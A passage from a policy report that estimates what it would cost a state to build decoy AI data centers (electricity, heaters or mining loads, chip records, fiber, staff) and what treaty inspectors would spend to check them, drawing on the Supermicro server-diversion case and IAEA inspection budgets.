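Epoch AI's cost model supplies the inputs for the electricity bill. The average industrial price, weighted toward the states where companies are building data centers, is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83.40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Average utilization is 71 percent of IT power. The overhead for cooling and other losses is a factor of 1.14, which is lower than the 1.2 to 1.4 used above because it is an average over the year, whereas a connection has to cope with the hottest day. For the reference site:

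- average load = 100 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 = 80.9 MW
- annual use = 80.9 MW × 8,760 hours = about 709,000 MWh
- annual cost = 709,000 MWh × $83.40 = about $59 million

The table varies the price and the utilization. The prices of 5 and 12 cents are illustrative. Utilization of 30 percent could represent a site that is still filling up, and 90 percent could represent one running near full capacity.

| Utilization | Average load | 5 cents per kWh | 8.34 cents per kWh | 12 cents per kWh |
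|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 MW | $15 million | $25 million | $36 million |
| 71% | 81 MW | $35 million | $59 million | $85 million |
| 90% | 103 MW | $45 million | $75 million | $108 million |

The low row matters because a decoy needn't imitate a full building. Data centers come online in stages over months or years, as Epoch AI observes, so an analyst would not find a 100 MW site with a 34 MW load strange. (The overhead factor would probably be somewhat higher at such a low load, which the table ignores.)

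At the middle values, each month costs about $4.9 million. Three months would cost $15 million, six months $30 million and two years $118 million. One month may be too short to attract attention, since Landsat would pass only once or twice and clouds could spoil the images. Three months at the cheapest combination in the table would cost less than $4 million, and two years at the most expensive would cost $216 million.

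A year's electricity would cost $59 million, a little over 2 percent of the $2.6 billion cost of the servers and networking it would normally run. The power bill would be unlikely to deter a state that could afford the building.

### Heaters, mining machines and ordinary servers

Before a new data center's servers arrive, engineers test its electrical and cooling systems at full load using load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers will. A decoy could run load banks instead of servers, but they would earn nothing, so the decoy's owner would pay the whole $59 million a year plus the cost of buying or renting them.

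Cryptocurrency mining machines turn electricity into heat just as completely, but they also earn money. At the middle values, the net cost would fall to about $30 million a year if mining income covered half of the electricity bill, and to $15 million if it covered three quarters. If it covered the whole bill, the load would cost nothing beyond the machines. The share covered depends on the price of the currency, the local price of power and the age of the machines, all of which change quickly.

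Ordinary servers, for uses such as web hosting or company databases, can also pay for themselves if there are customers. But they cost far more to install than heaters, so they make sense as a load only if the state was going to buy them anyway. The marginal cost is then the extra cost of running them in this building instead of somewhere more convenient.

The cheaper loads give the site an innocent explanation, which is a drawback for the deceiver. A mine has an operator, recognizable machines and usually neighbors who know what it is, and an ordinary data center has customers. An analyst who learns of them has a reason to rule out the site. Heaters cost more but provide no such explanation, so the suspicion of a secret AI site remains. To benefit from the mine's low cost, the deceiver would have to hide its purpose, which might reduce the income.

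### Telling AI work from other loads

A megawatt of heat is the same whether it comes from an AI chip, a mining machine or a heater, so neither a thermal image nor a monthly electricity bill can distinguish them. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to classify the work of known chips by their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the method. It should be harder still at an undeclared site, where the observer doesn't know what hardware is inside.

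Months of detailed, reliable meter readings might help an analyst distinguish AI training from other uses of electricity. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If the chips fall idle during an interruption, a minute-by-minute record would show a drop in demand. Heaters would not ordinarily produce such drops. Mines often reduce their load when electricity becomes expensive, and ordinary servers tend to be busier when their users are awake. But the readings come from the host's utility, and if it were willing to falsify the total, it could falsify these patterns too.

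Whether a load attracts attention depends on its size. A 100 kW load is similar to those of millions of businesses. A 1 MW load resembles that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. A 10 MW load is noticeable to the utility, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that it still blends in with other flat loads, including those of chip factories, chemical plants and large campuses. They also cite an estimate, probably an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are larger than 10 MW.

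Far fewer kinds of facility could explain a 100 MW load. The Institute for Progress compares that demand to 75,000 homes, or to an electric arc furnace melting 150 tons of steel. A furnace works in batches, so its load rises and falls, and an analyst who saw a flat 81 MW could probably rule it out. That would leave a smelter, another continuous industrial process, a large cryptocurrency mine or a data center. A smelter looks nothing like a data center from above. A cryptocurrency mine is the hardest to exclude, since the average American mine in the government's count draws about this much power and individual sites reach 500 MW or more.

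The reference site is thus large enough to stand out in a utility's load data and in thermal satellite images, but neither can show that it does AI work. A load of about 10 MW would cost less, roughly $7.3 million a year, but hundreds of legitimate sites have similar loads, and it might never prompt an inspection.

### The added price of an operating decoy

A real load also needs equipment inside the building, and the middle version of the visual decoy, which costs $443 million in the United States, lacks most of it. A complete building without servers costs $1,063 million, so the missing equipment costs up to $620 million. The table assumes that half of this equipment is enough, because heaters don't need the batteries and duplicate circuits that protect chips from a power failure. For China, where the gap between the two versions is $414 million, the table uses American prices for the connection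 and the electricity.

| Starting point | Connection | Indoor equipment | Electricity for one year | Added price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New visual decoy, United States | $100 million | $310 million | $59 million | $469 million |
| New visual decoy, China | $100 million | $207 million | $59 million | $366 million |
| Idle data center, complete and connected | None | None | $59 million | $59 million |
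| The same, with mining that covers half the bill | None | None | $30 million | $30 million plus machines |

In the United States, a new operating decoy would therefore cost about $912 million in its first year, roughly twice as much as the visual version and about a quarter of the $3.8 billion for a real site. Buying all the indoor equipment would raise the total to $1.22 billion. Both decoy totals exclude land, the heaters and any loss from displacing a real data center. They may also count some grid costs twice, since electricity prices already recover part of them. For example, E3 calculates that a hypothetical 100 MW data center under Dominion's new tariff would pay $37 million more than it cost to serve.

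Most of the added cost is for things that an ordinary data center could use later. Only the electricity is used up. For a state that already has an idle, fully equipped hall, electricity is almost the entire cost of turning a visual decoy into an operating one. At the middle values, six months of electricity would cost less than 1 percent of what a real site costs.

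## The cost of believable chip deliveries, fiber and staff

A documented decoy is an operating decoy with matching chip deliveries, fiber connections and staff. Fiber and staff are cheap, but chips are the hardest signal to imitate, partly because they are expensive. Servers and networking make up about two thirds of a real data center's capital cost, or $2.6 billion of the reference site's $3.8 billion. Chips are also hard to imitate because a handful of companies make the world's AI chips, and their sales records show how many they sold and to whom. Inspectors may therefore be able to show that too few chips are unaccounted for to fill a suspicious building.

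### How complete the chip accounts are

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to a known owner, but not necessarily to a known building. Accounts of sites are less complete. Epoch AI's database covers about 45 percent of computing capacity, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 systems, compiled from public sources, covers 10 to 20 percent of the total.

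The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a much higher figure. Its Plan A is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author contributed to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest. The 78 percent is what outside researchers have already traced, while the 98.5 percent is a forecast that assumes the governments have access to company records and the American government makes only good decisions.

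The gaps are easier to compare as numbers of chips. The last column divides each gap by the 77,000 H100s that the reference site could hold.

| Gap in the account | Chips | Reference sites they could fill |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet traced to an owning company | 4.5 million | 58 |
| Likely to remain after more tracing (Koopmanschap and Barten) | About 1 million | 13 |
| 1.5 percent of today's chips (Plan A) | About 300,000 | 4 |

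The number of missing chips limits how many decoys can be believable at once. Suppose analysts had a list of 50 suspicious buildings, each the size of the reference site. A million missing chips could fill at most 13 of them, so the average chance that a building was full would be at most 26 percent. With 300,000 missing chips, the limit would be about 8 percent. If fewer than 77,000 were missing, no building of that size could be full, and spending more on a decoy could not make it believable as a full one.

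Plan A would also move the chips it located into licensed data centers that the other side could audit. Inspectors may worry just as much about the chips still missing, even if there are fewer of them. Astral Codex Ten ranks the missing 1.5 percent as the second-biggest risk of letting the agreement run too long, because a state could use hidden chips to train a dangerous military AI over a decade or more. Inspectors who took that danger seriously might visit a building even if the chance of finding chips there was only 8 percent.

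### Real chips and false records

A state could try to make a decoy more convincing by putting some real chips in it. At $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, filling 1 percent of the reference site would cost $26 million and buy the equivalent of about 770 H100s. These would raise no suspicion if the state had declared them, but if it hadn't, the site would probably violate the treaty itself and be worth inspecting. The strictest threshold among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers. That is roughly $540,000 worth of equipment at the reference site's average of about $34,000 per chip, including networking.

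The alternative is to fake the delivery records without buying the chips. A real delivery leaves records with the seller, the shipping company, customs and a bank, so records forged by the buyer will not match the seller's. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies make the chips and their components. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into those chips. If someone invented a delivery of 77,000 chips, an auditor with access to these companies' records should find no matching memory sales either.

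This check is weaker when a state controls its own supply chain. If the supposed delivery consisted of chips designed by Huawei and made by SMIC, both Chinese companies, the Chinese government could influence both the buyer's and the seller's records. Inspectors in the factories could solve this problem for new chips, but they could not reconstruct reliable records for chips made before the treaty.

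None of the sources here estimates the cost of false records. Falsifying records is probably cheap compared with constructing a building, and the main risk is that another company's books will contradict them. Incomplete records are safer for the deceiver than false ones, because an outsider who can't find a chip's owner can't tell whether the cause is concealment or poor bookkeeping.

### The Supermicro case

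Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to it with conspiring to send such servers to China illegally. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms their links to the company and notes that the company is not a defendant.

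The fullest official summary is a Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and everything in it is an allegation. Prosecutors say the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the release, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 then sent them to China without the licenses that American law requires. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

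The alleged scheme was large enough to have supplied most of the reference site. Its $2.5 billion is close to the $2.6 billion that the site's servers and networking would cost, and the servers diverted in those few weeks would have filled about a fifth of the site. The number of servers is less clear. If a server holds eight chips and costs about $270,000 with its share of the networking, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,000. An FBI official in the same press release refers to "hundreds" of diverted servers, which is hard to reconcile with that total unless he was counting something else.

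*Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Company-1 became one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers, and that the rapid growth in its orders attracted attention inside Supermicro. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

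An auditor could have checked the leases by asking for a satellite image showing the cooling plant and substation. At $26 million per megawatt, $2.5 billion worth of servers needs about 96 MW of IT power, with cooling and a substation to match. Although a lease can be forged for very little money, the outdoor equipment for a site this size costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Prosecutors say the defendants instead used thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to make auditors believe the real ones were still in storage. Some were in a warehouse rented by Company-1 during an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were there again in December 2025 during an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, which enforces the export rules. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) adds that Sun allegedly made false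 statements to the inspecting officer.

The Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass that inspection, but does not give the officer's conclusion. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that the officer did not see the real servers because they were already in China, which leaves open whether the officer believed the replicas were real. Prosecutors brought charges three months later, but the department does not explain in its press release whether the inspection contributed to them.

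Liaw and Sun initially pleaded not guilty, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, a Russian report citing Bloomberg. On October 8, 2026, Sun changed his plea and admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that he made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw still denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but that report is the only source for the new date. Supermicro has dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, according to Tom's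 Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

### What the replicas show about decoys

If the allegations are true, people with billions of dollars in sales at stake thought replicas had a reasonable chance of satisfying an inspector. Replicas can only work if the inspector relies on appearance and serial-number labels instead of reading the number from the chip itself.

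The case also shows that a review of documents may reveal little. Gerut says that Supermicro's board commissioned an independent review in 2024, after the company's auditor resigned. The reviewers examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company tried to evade the rules. Part of the alleged scheme dates from that year, although the 11 transactions may not have included any of Company-1's orders.

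This case can't give a success rate for replicas, because schemes that fooled everyone remain unknown and even here the result of the government inspection is uncertain. The replicas were also compliance dummies, so they had to pass a close look, whereas a decoy facility would already have served its purpose by the time anyone looked closely. Company-1 could use the same replicas twice, but a decoy's owner would have little use for them after the first visit.

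For decoys, the diversion matters more than the replicas. Records that trace chips to their owners might have listed these servers under a company in Southeast Asia while they were allegedly running in China. Once such a case becomes public, other governments have reason to trust those records less and to take an unexplained building more seriously. Smuggling therefore makes decoys more believable at no cost to the state that builds them.

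### The price of old, broken and replica servers

The Department of Justice does not give a price for the replicas, so this estimate uses a range of assumed prices. The reference site's 77,000 H100s would fill about 9,600 servers. The same number of replicas would cost $4.8 million at $500 each, $19 million at $2,000 each, and $96 million at $10,000 each. Even the highest figure is less than 4 percent of the price of real servers and networking.

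Old servers are harder to price because people disagree about how quickly they lose value. Epoch AI calculates that a 1 GW data center costs about $13 billion a year if its IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. If equipment loses the same amount of value every year, a four-year-old set for the reference site would be worth nothing with a three-year lifespan and about $1.1 billion with a seven-year one. These are accounting values, and a shortage of chips could push the market price higher.

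Old servers that still work have the same drawback as new ones, because a treaty would count their chips. Broken servers would be cheaper, but Epoch AI's cost model doesn't include a price for them. They also complicate counting chips, because a state can claim that missing chips failed and were scrapped, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it. Since no one outside can see into the hall, the cheapest option is to leave the racks empty.

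### Fiber

Epoch AI estimates fiber costs as follows:

fiber cost = route length × cost per kilometer + equipment

Its model estimates the route length from the spacing of power plants, which stands in for the distance between data centers. It takes the cost per kilometer from a study of American fiber construction and the equipment cost from retailers' prices. The published description doesn't include the resulting amounts, so the inputs here are assumptions. A 50-kilometer route at $60,000 per kilometer with $2 million of equipment would cost $5 million. A 10-kilometer route at $20,000 per kilometer with $500,000 of equipment would cost $700,000. A 100-kilometer route through difficult ground, at $200,000 per kilometer with $10 million of equipment, would cost $30 million, which is still less than 1 percent of the cost of a real site.

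Fiber is also weak evidence. Outsiders may notice the digging or the contract, but once the cable is underground they can't see whether it carries any data. A secret training site might not need much capacity. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could deliver 60 terabytes of training data in about 13 hours, though training one model across several distant sites would need far more capacity. A modest connection therefore doesn't rule out a site, but a site with no connection would be hard to believe, as with the idle halls in western China that lack fiber.

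### Staff

Epoch AI calculates staff costs by multiplying the number of employees, from an analysis by the consultancy BCG, by wages from the jobs website Glassdoor. The description again omits the amounts. If the reference site employed 100 people at an average of $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the $850 million annual cost of owning and running a real site.

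The rest of the cost model offers a rough check. Of the $850 million, servers and networking account for $624 million, the building and land for $156 million and electricity for $59 million. That leaves $11 million for everything else, including staff, maintenance, taxes and water. Rounding in the inputs could change the remainder by about $40 million, so all that can be said is that staff probably cost less than $50 million. (The model describes a 1 GW site. A smaller one probably needs more people per megawatt, since it still needs guards and technicians around the clock.)

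Outsiders can detect staff from cars in the parking lot, job advertisements and, in some countries, tax or social insurance records. Koopmanschap and Barten also list monitoring where AI researchers work as a way to find hidden computing. Such monitoring is more useful for finding a secret project than for testing a particular building, because researchers can use a data center from hundreds of kilometers away, so a site with only guards and technicians would look normal.

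### The added price of a documented decoy

The table combines the assumptions for fiber, staff and replicas. The low case has 50 employees at $50,000 each and no replicas, and the high case has 200 employees at $150,000 each and the most expensive replicas.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber | $0.7 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Staff for one year | $2.5 million | $10 million | $30 million |
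| Replica servers | None | $19 million | $96 million |
| Total | $3 million | $34 million | $156 million |

Replicas account for more than half of the $34 million middle total, although a decoy may not need any. Without them, the total would be $15 million. The next table adds the full $34 million to the price of an operating decoy. It uses the same wage and fiber assumptions for China, which probably makes the result for China too high.

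| Starting point | Operating decoy, first year | Documented decoy, first year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building, United States | $912 million | $946 million | 4% |
| New building, China | $662 million | $696 million | 5% |
| Idle data center, complete and connected | $59 million | $93 million | 58% |

For a new building, the extra cost of believable chip deliveries, fiber and staff is smaller than the uncertainty in the price of the shell. For an idle data center, it is a large share of a small total. But if the site already has fiber and the owner already employs guards and technicians there, the extra cost could be close to zero.

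### People who know the truth

A bigger problem than the expense may be the number of people who would learn that the site is a decoy, since any of them might tell the other side. Technicians would know the racks were empty or full of heaters, network engineers would see that almost no data passed through the connection, and suppliers would know they had never sold the site any AI chips.

If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of revealing the truth within a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

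chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| People who know | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

No one knows the value of *p*, which must depend on the country, the pay and the punishment. People's decisions to talk are also unlikely to be independent, since colleagues may be equally loyal or equally frightened. But the table shows how quickly a small individual risk adds up. If 100 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of talking, only 37 percent of such decoys would last the year. If an exposed decoy were worthless, the average spending per surviving decoy would be the price divided by 0.37. For a new American decoy at $946 million, that is about $2.6 billion, as much as the real servers would have cost. Reselling the equipment would reduce this figure, and a decoy inspected in its first few months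 would face less risk that someone had already talked.

The Supermicro case suggests that a fairly large group can keep a secret for some time. Prosecutors say that, besides the three defendants, brokers and executives at Company-1 took part. AsiaOne dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. Those involved had a financial reason to stay silent and faced prison if caught, up to 20 years for the most serious of the original charges. Sun made his plea deal only after his arrest, and Patel expects a plea like his to produce a cooperating witness. A treaty partner can't arrest the staff of a decoy in another country, so it would have to offer them something other than a plea deal, such as money or asylum.

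An insider may also do less damage to a decoy than to a hidden facility. If an insider reports secret chips, inspectors have a reason to visit and can confirm the report. But a guilty government would also claim that a building is empty, so inspectors could hardly cancel a visit because an insider said the same, unless the insider had strong evidence, such as dated photographs of the hall or purchase orders for the heaters. Staff who don't know the truth may even help the deceiver, because a guard who believes the building is a secret AI site could tell a foreign government about it.

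After an inspection of a decoy finds nothing, the host can present itself as the victim of a false accusation. If a former employee then produced orders for replica servers, the accuser could show that the host had set out to mislead it, and the host would lose most of the political benefit of that claim. That risk lasts as long as the employee is alive and has the documents.

Existing proposals give someone who knows a data center is a decoy little reason to come forward. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programs and other incentives to reveal hidden data centers, but such a program might pay nothing for information about an empty one. Rewarding people who report deliberate decoys as well would cost the treaty's members very little and would raise the deceiver's risk of exposure at every site.

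More people know the site is a decoy at each level of imitation. The builders of a visual decoy can finish the shell and outdoor plant without knowing what will go inside. An operating decoy needs people to install and run a load that they can see isn't AI. Documenting the site adds only about $34 million in the middle case, but it could double the number of people who know.

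## The cost of checking a suspicious site, from a new image to a visit

The inspecting side's part of the cost ratio is the amount it spends to find out what a suspicious building contains. Before it asks to go inside, it can try several remote checks, some of which cost only a few thousand dollars. Visits cost far more, and the best guide to their price is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It carries out thousands of inspections a year and publishes its budget.

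### What inspectors cost

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives a proposed 2026 budget of €172.4 million for safeguards, the agency's term for this checking. The document counts one dollar as one euro, and so do the calculations below. Their dollar figures are therefore slightly too low, because a euro was worth more than a dollar in 2025.

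In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. Its budget works out to about $55,000 per activity, or $59,000 per inspection using the 2019 and 2020 figure of 2,900 inspections a year.

Costs per day are more useful for pricing an unusual visit. According to an IAEA brochure, almost 850 people do this work, and inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. Nuclear Engineering International reports the same total of field days for 2023. If each inspector's days are counted separately, the whole budget comes to about $12,300 per field day. Divided among all staff, it comes to about $203,000 per person a year, or $920 per working day. The cost per field day is much higher because each day in the field takes about 13 days of staff time, mostly for planning, analysis and support.

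### Remote checks

The cheapest check is another satellite image. If an image costs $3,000 and an analyst spends two days on it, the total is about $5,000. The image price is an assumption, as are the thermal image prices and staff times below. Results may come within days if the sky is clear. A new image might expose a crude visual decoy, such as one whose substation has no power lines, but not one with real outdoor equipment.

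Two thermal images taken at night, at an assumed $5,000 each, and three days of analysis would cost about $13,000. Clouds could stretch the work to several weeks. A drone flight would cost $1,000 but would need the host's permission. A cold building might still be a real data center awaiting its chips, so a cold result would make a visit less urgent but wouldn't prove that the site is a decoy. An operating decoy would give off heat, so it would look like a real data center in this test.

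A records review is the first check likely to expose an operating decoy. A building that draws 81 MW but has no chip deliveries, no fiber and hardly any staff is probably not an AI data center. The review would cost $18,000 for two analysts working for two weeks. A foreign chip supplier required by treaty to cooperate could answer within days, whereas the host's utility might take months. A decoy with supporting records could pass this check too, particularly while many of the world's chips have no confirmed owner.

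Instruments at the edge of the site are another option if the host allows them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that power draw, heat and network bandwidth measured there can give clues about what a data center is doing. Heaters can reproduce the power draw and heat, so bandwidth is the most useful measurement for exposing an operating decoy, though low traffic is only weak evidence that a site is a decoy.

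### A formal request for explanation

A treaty could also let the inspecting side ask the host to explain the building. Mauricio Baker describes how the IAEA uses such requests in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Syria told the agency that some suspicious material was for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed it as being for acid filtration. Iran said nothing had happened at a certain location during a given period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this. In other cases the two governments simply didn't answer. Baker concludes that a believable cover story is hard to write.

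This is less helpful against a decoy, since its owner can truthfully say the building is empty and still not be believed. The request might still produce something analysts can check, such as an invoice for heaters or an offer to open the doors, but an owner who wanted the suspicion to continue would provide neither.

A formal request costs little but can take years to resolve. If it took 100 working days of staff time a year, the annual cost would be $92,000. The IAEA (2025) reports that it asked Iran in 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that inspectors visited three of four undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020. They found man-made uranium particles at all three. In 2025 the IAEA was still seeking an explanation. Inspectors under an AI treaty could not wait that long, because a hidden facility could finish a forbidden run in a month. Formal requests would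 need a deadline of days or weeks, after which the inspecting side could ask for a visit.

### A short visit

The IAEA's average of $55,000 is too low for a challenge inspection because it mostly reflects routine work. Inspectors usually visit declared facilities whose layout they know, and where the agency may already have cameras and seals. On the brochure's figures, an average activity takes fewer than five inspector-days. Only 183 of the 3,011 verifications in 2018 were complementary accesses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These visits happen at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes as little as two hours', and are closer to what an AI treaty would need. The IAEA's special inspections are closer still, but Baker notes that the agency rarely uses them.

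A visit to the reference site might need ten inspectors for three days. At $12,300 per inspector-day, that is about $370,000.

The team would probably also need better-paid people than the IAEA's. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari based on a database of 33 arms control treaties, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine learning engineers at the leading companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Five such engineers, working for five days including travel time, would add $57,000 to $340,000 in pay. Recognizing a heater doesn't take such an engineer, but the inspecting side has to choose the team before it knows what is in the building. That brings the total to roughly $430,000 to $710,000.

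The marginal cost of a visit could be well below $430,000, since an inspectorate would employ the staff anyway. But if decoys became common, the inspectorate would have to hire more people, and the full cost would be the better estimate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an idea of how long a challenge inspection might last. It limits one to 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. Fifteen inspectors for the full 84 hours would cost about $650,000 at the IAEA's daily rate. Staffing might be a tighter limit than money. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues report, so three such visits at once would occupy almost half of them. New START capped inspections at 18 a year. If each had taken ten inspectors two days, a year's visits would have cost $4.4 million at the same rate. Two nuclear powers could easily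 have afforded that, but the cap would have made each visit valuable.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would also make decoys more effective, because a decoy's owner would only have to set off the trigger, and no analyst could decide that the evidence was too weak to justify a visit.

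### A full equipment count

It takes longer to confirm that a site holds very few AI chips, or exactly the number its owner declared, than to see that a hall is empty. An IAEA publication that Baker cites says a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. With ten inspectors, that comes to 70 to 140 inspector-days, or about $860,000 to $1.7 million.

Counting the servers at the reference site could take longer. If a pair of inspectors needed five minutes to open and identify each server, five pairs would need 20 eight-hour days to check all 9,600. Those 200 inspector-days would cost about $2.5 million.

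The table lists the checks in order of price. The first four costs depend on the assumed image prices and staff times, and the last two depend on the IAEA's daily rate.

| Check | Direct cost | Likely duration | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New satellite image | $5,000 | Days | A crude visual decoy |
| Two thermal images | $13,000 | Days to weeks | A visual decoy, though a site awaiting chips looks the same |
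| Request for records | $18,000 | Weeks to months | An operating decoy without matching deliveries or staff |
| Formal request for explanation | $92,000 a year | Weeks to years | A decoy whose owner makes a mistake or wants to end the dispute |
| Short visit | $430,000 to $710,000 | About three days | Any decoy, given full access |
| Full equipment count | $860,000 to $2.5 million | One to four weeks | Any decoy, including one with a few real chips |

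The four remote checks together cost about $128,000 in the first year, less than a third of the price of a short visit. But they are slow, and a documented decoy could pass all of them. If the inspecting side is already strongly suspicious, going straight from a thermal image to a visit would cost several hundred thousand dollars more but could save months.

The order of the checks matters more with 50 suspicious buildings, because new images of all 50 would cost $250,000, while visiting them all would cost about $22 million to $36 million, or 12 to 21 percent of the IAEA's safeguards budget.

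### Baker's estimates for AI inspections

In 2023 Baker compared the burden of inspecting AI chips with that of inspecting nuclear material, using the number of visits, the number of items examined and the output lost to interruptions. On each measure, he expected the burden of AI inspections to be lower than that of the IAEA's inspections or at most ten times as high.

| Measure, per year | IAEA | AI inspections | Main assumptions for AI |
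|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 2,900 | Similar | 100 to 1,000 large data centers, of which fewer hold advanced AI chips |
| Items examined | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 | 2.5 billion AI chips in the world; a violation uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year |
| Share of world output lost | 0.002% | 0.006% | Examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day; AI chips produce all of the world's output |

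Several of these assumptions were chosen to make AI inspections look expensive. No one expects AI chips to produce all of the world's output, and 2.5 billion chips is more than 100 times the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten report. Baker warns that his calculations use "extremely rough approximations" and that readers should not treat them as robust predictions.

His estimate of items examined uses a sampling formula:

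items to examine = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here *p* is the desired chance of finding a violation, *M* is the number of chips a violation needs, *N* is the total number of chips, and *F* is the number of inspection rounds a year. Baker sets *p* at 90 percent. With 20.2 million chips instead of 2.5 billion, and one round a year, inspectors would need to examine between about 460 and 4,650 chips. Catching a month-long run on 10,000 chips could require 12 rounds a year, or about 56,000 chips in total. That is still only a third of the number of items the IAEA examines.

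The number of visits is closer to his estimate. Three visits a year to each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW would total about 1,000 to 4,000 visits, compared with the IAEA's 3,150 activities.

However, the formula assumes that inspectors can draw a random sample from all the chips in question. It doesn't estimate how many unexplained buildings they will have to visit to find chips outside the sample. A state can increase that number by building decoys, without adding any chips, so Baker's estimates are more reliable for declared sites than for suspicious ones.

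Later work has focused on whether inspections are practical and how to reduce the number needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are possible today but are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say that level isn't yet feasible. Exposing a decoy would take less, because inspectors only have to establish that the chips are absent. Baker and colleagues propose devices that read the traffic between chips or measure their power use, which would let inspectors check known data centers without repeatedly examining the hardware.

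In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that monitoring equipment would have to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These figures suggest how much cost states might accept. For the reference site's $2.6 billion of servers and networking, the limits are $260 million and $26 million. A $710,000 visit every month would cost $8.5 million a year, well below both. The cost of stopping the site's work could reach the lower limit much sooner.

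### What a stopped data center loses

At Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, the reference site costs its owner $850 million a year, so a full stop wastes about $2.3 million a day and saves only about $160,000 of that in electricity. The true figure could be higher, because Epoch AI's earlier model of a 100 MW site with H100 servers gave $10.8 million per megawatt, or about $3 million a day.

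At an honest site, a three-day interruption would waste about $7 million, at least ten times the price of the inspectors' visit. A two-week interruption would waste $33 million, more than Cankaya's preferred limit of 1 percent.

Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by stopping only part of the site. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, a sample of 44 chips would idle 4,400, or about 6 percent of the site, and cost the owner roughly $130,000. A sample of 450 would idle 58 percent and cost about $1.4 million.

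A decoy does no real work, so its owner loses nothing by shutting it down. If it runs heaters, turning them off saves the owner about $160,000 a day. The owner can therefore agree to a long shutdown that would hurt the operator of a real data center. Inspectors could treat a quick, unconditional offer to shut down as weak evidence that a site is a decoy, although a real operator with a few idle weeks might make the same offer.

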